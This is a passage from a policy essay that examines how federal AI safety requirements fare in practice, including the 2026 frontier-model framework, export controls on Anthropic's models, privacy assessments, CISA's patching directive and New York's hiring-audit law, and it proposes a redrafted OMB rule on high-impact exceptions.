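Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on October 13, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner runs technology policy work at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published Conner's reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together they do, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the government had just taken its main rival's best models off the market.

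Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the lack of a statute, published rules or court review. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, though nobody has reported anything like this.

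The administration says the framework is voluntary and points to the sentence that disclaims licensing. When the order came out, the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). On the export controls, Commerce says it acted within its existing powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

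The legal part of this defense is better than Conner allows in calling the government's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorizes, and another section leaves each department's existing legal authority intact. Commerce cited export control law in its letter to Anthropic, so it could restrict the models without breaching the order. The letter is also doubtful evidence that the order itself became stricter, because Commerce was using a different law, though at the same time and on the same subject.

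The request to OpenAI is better evidence because it came from offices whose heads the order names as consultants on the framework, and because it used the order's idea of trusted partners. OpenAI also linked the limited release to the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was working with the administration on the order's framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

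Whether this counts as a demand depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which outsiders cannot know. OpenAI called the limited release "the strongest path to broader availability", so it apparently expected a refusal to delay the model further. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. If OpenAI had felt free to refuse, it would probably have launched the model on the planned date.

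Conner's word "system" is harder to support. A licensing system covers every company that wants to release a certain kind of product, whereas the government handled two cases within a month in different ways, which could equally be improvisation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, took that view. PYMNTS reports that he told Politico approval had become "almost vibes-based". Under the unpublished framework, the government may since have settled into a routine for approvals or returned to the voluntary scheme in the order.

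### How a voluntary order came to bind

Four conditions seem to have mattered, and most of OMB's rules for agencies have at most the first.

The order's text was vague. J. Benton Heath wrote in Just Security on June 8 that key elements of the process were "undefined or inscrutable". OMB's vague phrases about testing and "principal basis" mostly let agencies do less, because the agencies that interpret them also have to do the work. Under the order on AI models, government officials interpret the text and companies do the work, so vagueness favors the side that wants more done. In Matland's terms, the order was both unclear and contested, and in that situation the stronger coalition tends to win.

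The government also borrowed a strong power from export control law, which requires companies to get a license before sending certain technology abroad. Commerce can privately tell a single firm by letter that a particular transaction now needs a license. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. These letters take effect without a public rule or a hearing. By Kessler's account, they needed no other agency's agreement either, so they had far fewer clearance points than the Oakland project.

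It is far from clear that the power covers what Commerce did. The main question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of software as not an export. It also cites a pending bill that would give the department power over remote access. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries.

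The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument in more detail. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology or its source code. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the model's code or weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of its answers. But engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, and the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison seems to favor the companies, although copying a model through its answers may be the more serious risk.

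Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the controls on June 23. Commerce lifted them a week later, which may let the court close the case without deciding whether they were lawful. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, but this time it complied and negotiated. The talks brought its models back in under three weeks, and few lawsuits move that fast. A power that might not hold up in court can still work well against companies that will soon need the government's goodwill for their next release.

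The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part in the framework. With so few parties, officials can quickly contact them all, whereas OMB has thousands of AI uses to watch.

Finally, senior people cared about the result. The President had planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but pulled it at the last moment because it might harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes "intense, daily talks" between the government and Anthropic while the block lasted. At the Small Business Administration, by contrast, the AI governance board hadn't met by September.

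Delay also put pressure on OpenAI, because the public couldn't use GPT-5.6 while the company and officials were still talking. ICE felt no such pressure over Mobile Fortify, which stayed in use while its safeguards were unfinished.

Holding up a release also takes less expertise than testing a model well. Khan complained that the administration had done no preparatory work and hadn't hired the experts it needed. Those gaps would have made a testing program weak or late, but they didn't stop Lutnick from sending a letter. They may even have made a blunt restriction more attractive, because officials who can't quickly judge a bypass technique have reason to stop everything until someone can.

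We can't tell from this one episode which conditions were necessary, because they all occurred together. Other factors could also explain what happened. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and some people blamed a grudge against Anthropic. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" and worried about "politically unfavored actors". A grudge can't fully explain the government's actions, because OpenAI had to wait as well. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order and a threat of prosecution three days after its launch, and the public record doesn't explain the difference.

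### A rule that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 3 that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

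There are fair reasons to keep part of the framework secret. Developers could train a model to do well on a published test, and attackers could learn from it which abilities the government fears most. Those reasons don't apply to which models are covered, how long a review can last, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests classified tests alongside a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

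Without the text, outsiders can't tell strict enforcement from lax enforcement. A new model released with no visible delay may have passed a demanding test, fallen below the threshold, or come from a company with friends in the White House. The four conditions for a good departure from a text, set out earlier for agencies, also apply here. The restriction on Fable had a reason in the system itself, the bypass that Amazon found. But Lutnick's letter didn't give that reason, and there is no record of an independent body agreeing to the decision. Anthropic's tests suggest that the immediate gain in security was small, though the company has an interest in saying so. The larger gain may be Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

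Calling this testing a requirement that survived would be a stretch, because a requirement is something a developer can comply with and others can check. In the summer of 2026, the government showed that it can hold up a release when senior officials want to. If those officials or their successors lost interest, the practice could end without any repeal. The agencies may have carried out the order's actual instruction, to build a voluntary framework, exactly as written.

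Anthropic and Conner want roughly the same remedy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day it lost its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials would probably find such a law slower to use than a letter, because they would have to give reasons and a company could contest them.

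## Which design features help a requirement survive

OMB told agencies to publish compliance plans and to test their riskiest AI. By late 2024 the 24 largest agencies had all published plans, but outsiders still can't tell how well any of them tests its AI. This difference is partly because testing is harder than writing a plan, and probably also because of how the two requirements were designed.

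People who want federal AI safety requirements to last usually propose some mix of nine features, from clearer scope to outside audits. The effects of these features are hard to separate in federal AI policy because OMB's memos reach every agency at the same time. Older rules on privacy, cybersecurity and hiring software allow better comparisons, although none is an experiment.

### Two privacy assessments of the same technology

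Since 2002, the E-Government Act has required agencies to assess privacy effects before they build or buy a system that holds personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how two departments did this for the same technology, chips that can be read by radio.

The State Department wanted to put a chip containing the holder's details and photograph in every passport. Its assessment was a page and a half long and mentioned neither the chip technology nor any risk. Officials had worried since January 2003 that strangers could read the chips unnoticed, but the department did not order tests for this until February 2005, months after it finished the assessment. After public criticism, it added a shielded cover, a locking code and encryption, and the passport came out a year late.

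Homeland Security planned to put similar chips in forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders. Its two assessments came to more than 40 pages and set out the design, the threats and the remedies. The chip held only a number that pointed to a record in a database, so a stranger who read it would learn no personal details. The department gave up the plan in 2007 because the chips couldn't track who had left the country. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessment helped the department reach that decision.

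Congress created the position of privacy officer at Homeland Security by statute. The first officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported to the Secretary, hired lawyers and technologists, placed privacy staff inside the operating units, and helped set up a committee of outside experts. At the State Department, by contrast, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, whose post was later vacant for over a year.

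The privacy officer may not deserve all the credit, because Homeland Security was also a new department without settled habits, and its Secretary supported Kelly. Part of the account comes from an interview with Kelly. The reported compliance figures also favor State. For fiscal year 2006, Homeland Security reported that 76% of the systems that needed an assessment lacked a compliant one. State reported assessments for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology.

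A strong privacy office produced a very good assessment of one prominent program, but most of the department's systems had no assessment, and the good example did not spread to the rest of the department. EPIC (2024), a privacy advocacy group, told OMB that over the previous decade it had found many cases where Homeland Security, the FBI and other agencies failed to complete required assessments.

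Congress had roughly modeled the privacy assessment on the environmental impact statement, which a 1969 law requires for major federal projects. Many agencies resisted preparing impact statements too, but they took the duty more seriously after a President strengthened the White House council that oversaw it and judges began to halt projects. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court. Judges are also unlikely to do much to enforce OMB's AI memo, which creates no rights for the public.

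### A rule that a machine can check

A statute lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, issue binding orders to civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from November 2021, set up a catalog of software flaws that attackers are already using. Every flaw in it has a permanent identification number, a known fix and a deadline. The default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021. An agency that can't fix a machine in time must take it off the network, and CISA grants no waivers. Agencies report through a dashboard that draws on automatic scans.

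According to The Record's *CISA*, Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years, and that the share exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. He was also arguing against a budget cut at that hearing, and the figures don't show what agencies would have fixed without the order.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) gives a better comparison, using the security company Bitsight's outside scans of more than a million organizations. On average, organizations fixed 40% of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Agencies that had to obey the order were 63% more likely than other organizations to meet the deadline. If the two figures are comparable, agencies met about 65% of the deadlines.

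Bitsight can detect only internet-facing devices and about a fifth of the catalog. Other organizations had no duty to meet the deadlines, so agencies would be expected to do better. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the deadline, the scans and the statute. Still, this comparison is the best evidence in any of these cases that a binding rule changed what agencies did.

Agencies still miss many deadlines. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General (DOI OIG, 2025), in *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk*, found 9,384 listed flaws that the department had not fixed in time. The auditors blamed weak guidance and oversight from the chief information officer's staff, who did not keep a list of the systems that outsiders could reach over the internet. The auditors could count the overdue flaws, but the total isn't a failure rate because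 it depends on how many machines the department runs.

A scanner can detect whether a machine runs the corrected software, but not whether the benefits agency tested its fraud model fairly on honest claimants. It could check some facts about the model, such as whether the version in use is the one the agency tested, or how often examiners overturn a flag. OMB could use these checks to find missing and outdated tests, but not to identify bad ones.

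### Canada's questionnaire and New York's hiring law

Canada's Treasury Board adopted its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so a department can't avoid it by saying that a person makes the final decision. A questionnaire of about a hundred questions places each system on one of four levels based on its score, and departments must publish the result.

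Promised safeguards can lower the score. If they earn at least 80% of the available points, it falls by 15%. Suppose that a system scores 58%. That puts it on level III, where, under the original directive, a person had to make the final decision. With the discount, the score is

0.85 × 58% ≈ 49%

This puts the system on level II, where it could decide alone. A department could remove the human decision-maker by promising enough other safeguards.

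Departments had published only a few dozen assessments by late 2025, when Canada released a register of about 400 federal AI systems. A system without a published assessment doesn't necessarily violate the directive, because the directive at first exempted systems from before April 2020 and many AI tools play no part in decisions about people. Das and colleagues add that the register contains little information about how officials use their own judgment or what training they get, so it is of little help in finding the systems that should have an assessment.

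New York City's Local Law 144 lets the employers who carry it out also decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a requirement that employers get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion.

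Suppose an employer gives the AI score 34% of the weight, and the interview and work history 33% each. The law applies. If the employer moves one point from the score to the interview, the law no longer applies, although almost every applicant would get the same result.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The paper doesn't conclude that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report is violating the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law.

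New York City also had trouble telling whether companies were complying with its law on automated hiring tools. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city's consumer protection agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, and applicants may not know when an employer uses one, which may help explain the low number.

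The law was strong on paper, with a statutory basis, a detailed definition, an independent auditor and fines. But none of these protects an applicant whose employer decides that the law doesn't apply. Federal agencies differ from private employers in many ways, and they at least have to list their AI, but the first decision about coverage is just as important under OMB's memo.

### Rating the nine features

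In this section, a design feature is "supported" if a comparison or several independent cases suggest that it worked as expected. It is "plausible" if the evidence fits the feature having worked but also fits other explanations, and "untested" if nobody has tried it in a way that would show whether it works.

| Feature | How it is meant to work | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise scope | Officials know whether the duty applies to them | Supported for duties that outsiders can count |
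| Presumption of coverage, with published reasons for exceptions | An office that wants an exception has to argue for it in public | Plausible |
| Basis in statute | A new administration can't drop the duty by itself | Plausible |
| Named senior owner | Somebody with access to the agency's head has to answer for the result | Plausible |
| Independent reviewer | Someone with no stake in the launch looks for problems | Plausible |
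| Automatic consequences | A missed duty has an effect without a further decision | Untested |
| Money and staff | People have the time and skill to do the work | Plausible |
| Permanent identifiers and saved versions | Outsiders can follow a system and see what changed | Untested |
| Outside audit | Someone checks the work behind the form | Supported for finding failures, but not for fixing them |

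**A precise scope** helps a requirement survive. Agencies published far more plans after M-24-10 specified which agencies it covered, and CISA's order leaves little doubt about which flaws to fix. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that a rule state which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, which AI counts and what a missing answer means. New York's employers also had a precise definition, but precision makes it easier to stay just outside a rule's scope.

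The 2025 inventory provides limited evidence that agencies are more likely to publish reasons when they have to. They gave a reason for 109 of the 110 exceptions where OMB required one, but for only 10 of the 28 uses that they moved straight from the old top categories to "not high-impact". The requirement may not improve decisions, though, since many of the reasons were identical.

A requirement written into statute can survive when a President revokes one of the orders behind it, as the inventory did. But a statute doesn't guarantee compliance. The government missed every deadline in the AI in Government Act, and privacy assessments are still patchy after two decades as a legal requirement. A statute can also preserve a duty that an agency has played down. Homeland Security's September directive narrowed its privacy officer's role, but the act that created the department still gives that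 officer the broader duty to ensure that technology doesn't erode privacy protections.

Kelly's work at Homeland Security is the best evidence that putting a named official in charge of a requirement helps it survive. But every agency now has a Chief AI Officer, including the Small Business Administration, whose governance board did not meet. The title probably matters less than having time, staff and a boss who cares. Langevin also notes that some AI officers serve only in an acting capacity.

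There is less evidence that independent review helps a requirement survive. Homeland Security's privacy office met with privacy and immigration groups about the border chips, and their concerns shaped the later assessments and the final design. In New York, the employer hires the auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to keep the employer as a client. For federal AI, OMB's form has no question about whether a reviewer has ever changed anything.

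**Automatic consequences.** In all these cases, someone still has to act, whether an administrator who disconnects the machine, a judge who stops the project or an inspector who imposes the fine. CISA's order had no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so fear of a penalty doesn't explain agencies' better record. OMB once told agencies to submit privacy assessments with their budget requests, so a missing assessment could have cost them money. But OMB left privacy to a policy analyst with little authority to challenge an agency. An automatic consequence for AI might be a software license that stops working when the last test is a year old, though no agency seems to have tried this.

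The research on money and staff covers related subjects. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study by Bolton, Potter and Thrower of 22,000 regulations under White House review, which found that vacant posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads delayed the President's priorities. That study is about reviewing regulations, however, rather than testing models. Agencies do differ in capacity. According to Langevin, the General Services Administration has an AI safety team that examines potential high-impact uses. The much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency said it expected to grant no waivers, while it was still writing its policy for granting them.

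**Identifiers and versions.** CISA can track a flaw across a hundred agencies because each flaw keeps the same identifier. Das and colleagues want AI uses to have lasting identifiers too, along with saved versions of each entry and separate codes for different kinds of missing answers. These changes would save researchers a lot of work matching entries. They might also make officials more careful about deleting answers, though this is a guess.

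**Outside audit.** Another law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, requires an independent review of every agency's computer security each year, as VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains. The reviewers find many problems, including some that a checklist would miss. Commerce OIG, for example, reported that the Commerce Department had set up a required program for outsiders to report security flaws but had left out some of the systems it should have covered.

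An audit can find a problem without getting it fixed. Auditors rated the security program at Health and Human Services "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to HHS OIG. FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees* reports that Veterans Affairs also failed its audit for 2025 and disputed the findings. Both departments might have done worse without the audits, but anyone who proposes yearly AI audits should expect some agencies to fail them every year and carry on as before.

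### When the features conflict

Precise rules go out of date, and in June 2026 CISA replaced its 2021 order with one that sorts security flaws by risk. Urgency now depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws. CISA made the change partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack. Cloud vendors have until December 7, 2026 to adopt matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026), so there are no useful results yet.

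The older order lasted more than four years partly because CISA kept the catalog of flaws outside it. CISA added about 17 flaws a month to the catalog in 2023 without changing the duty to fix them. OMB could likewise keep its list of presumed high-impact purposes in an annex and revise it every year. That would make it easier to add purposes that pose new dangers, but also easier to drop a purpose that an influential agency doesn't want listed.

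Harsh consequences for noncompliance can make agencies report less honestly. NASA admitted in its inventory that the independent review of its one high-impact use was unfinished. If that admission had automatically shut the system off, someone at NASA would have had a strong reason to report that the review was finished. Automatic consequences therefore need to be backed by audits, or at least triggered by facts that a machine can check.

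Independence also has a drawback, because a person with no stake in a system often knows little about it. Kelly dealt with this by placing privacy staff inside the operating units while keeping a central office of experts. A small agency with only one specialist can't divide its staff this way.

### The objection that more procedure makes government worse

All nine features could slow an agency down, and some would create a lot of paperwork. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers trust procedure far too much, assuming that each extra step makes an agency more legitimate and accountable. He thinks these steps often take up staff time, cause delay and give well-organized interests more chances to block what they dislike. An agency that can't get anything done also loses public trust.

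Bagley's argument is about administrative law in general, but it also applies to AI requirements. An agency with one AI specialist can have that person spend a month documenting a translation tool or testing the fraud model. If OMB and the auditors count documents, the agency will get more credit for the documentation. Critics often cite even the environmental impact statement, which Bamberger and Mulligan treat as an eventual success. In 2020, the White House council that oversees these statements found that a full one took four and a half years on average.

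One reply to Bagley's worry is that the effect of delay depends on what is delayed. People go on breathing dirty air while an agency is slow to write a pollution rule, but slow testing of a face-matching app that officers already use usually doesn't delay its use. Bagley's worry still applies in full to a medical tool that patients are waiting for.

Skipping an assessment can also cause delays. The State Department skipped a proper assessment of its passport and then had to redesign it in public. Homeland Security dropped a chip that didn't work, which presumably saved money. These are only two examples, and someone who agrees with Bagley could find two in which an assessment delayed a good system without improving it.

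Bagley objects to the assumption that more procedure is better, but doesn't propose abolishing procedure. His objection applies to some of the nine features much more than others. Saving versions of an inventory takes almost no effort. A clear presumption may even save time, because officials argue less about coverage. Independent review takes skilled people away from other work, so it makes sense only for systems that can do real harm. The objection is strongest against rules that require another document about every system, and an agency that followed all the usual advice at once would probably end up with such rules.

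### Rewriting the rule on exceptions

M-25-21's rule for uses on the presumed high-impact list is worth redrafting because one decision removes all seven safeguards. An official can currently make that decision alone and only has to notify the chief AI officer.

The version below adds a stronger presumption with published reasons, an independent reviewer, and permanent identifiers with saved versions. Outside audits have better evidence behind them, but requiring them yearly would probably take an act of Congress, as it did for computer security.

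> An AI use is high-impact if its output controls or significantly influences the outcome of an activity on OMB's list, and it remains high-impact until the agency publishes an exception. In the exception, the agency must show that the output is not a principal basis for any decision or action with a significant effect. It must also state what the system produces, what officials do after they see the output, what other evidence they examine, and how often they reach a different result. For a new system, the agency must take that rate from a trial and replace it with the rate in actual use within six months. A reviewer who did not help develop the system and does not report to the office that will use it must agree to the exception in writing, and the agency must publish the reviewer's comments. Each use must keep the same public identifier while it is in the inventory. The agency must keep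 every earlier version of the entry online and give a reason for any change to a lower label, including a change straight to "not high-impact".

The first paragraph restores the wording of M-24-10, so the program office can no longer treat the principal-basis question as a reason to skip the list. The second requires facts that differ from system to system. Readers might not question the same sentence pasted into 32 entries, but they would know something was wrong if a department reported the same rate of disagreement in all of them.

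If examiners overturned only 1% of the fraud model's flags, the reviewer would have reason to ask how often the flags are wrong before agreeing to anything.

The workload looks manageable. If each exception took 20 hours, the 110 uses that had this label in 2025 would take 2,200 hours across the whole government, a little over one person's working year. The broader wording would cover more uses, and five times as many would occupy five or six people full-time.

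An official determined to keep the fraud model out of the category could still try, for example by inflating the rate at which examiners appear to disagree with it. Examiners often correct the reason code on a flag without changing what happens to the claim. If the office counts each correction as a "different result", it could report that examiners disagree with the model 15% of the time. OMB could respond by counting only cases in which the claimant's outcome changed, but it would then need a different measure for systems that don't handle claims.

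The official could also look for a friendly reviewer. A colleague in another program office counts as independent under the third paragraph, but may soon need a signature for their own exception, which gives them a reason to approve this one. Repeated dealings help officials cooperate, but here they would hurt claimants. It would be safer, though slower, for the chief AI officer to assign reviewers or for agencies to lend them to one another.

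Splitting the system is harder to prevent. An office could describe the software that gathers claim records in one entry and a score that helps managers "organize the workload" in another, so that each looks minor by itself. Or the office could retire the model and list the vendor's next version as a new product, with a new identifier and no history. OMB could require each entry to name the system it replaces, but somebody would have to notice when an office left that out.

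A program office can evade the requirement most easily by saying that its model doesn't significantly influence anything, or by leaving the model off the inventory. It then doesn't have to publish an exception or persuade a reviewer. The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot was also missing from the inventory. An auditor could look for unlisted systems by comparing the inventory with the agency's contracts and software bills, which the program office can't easily change.
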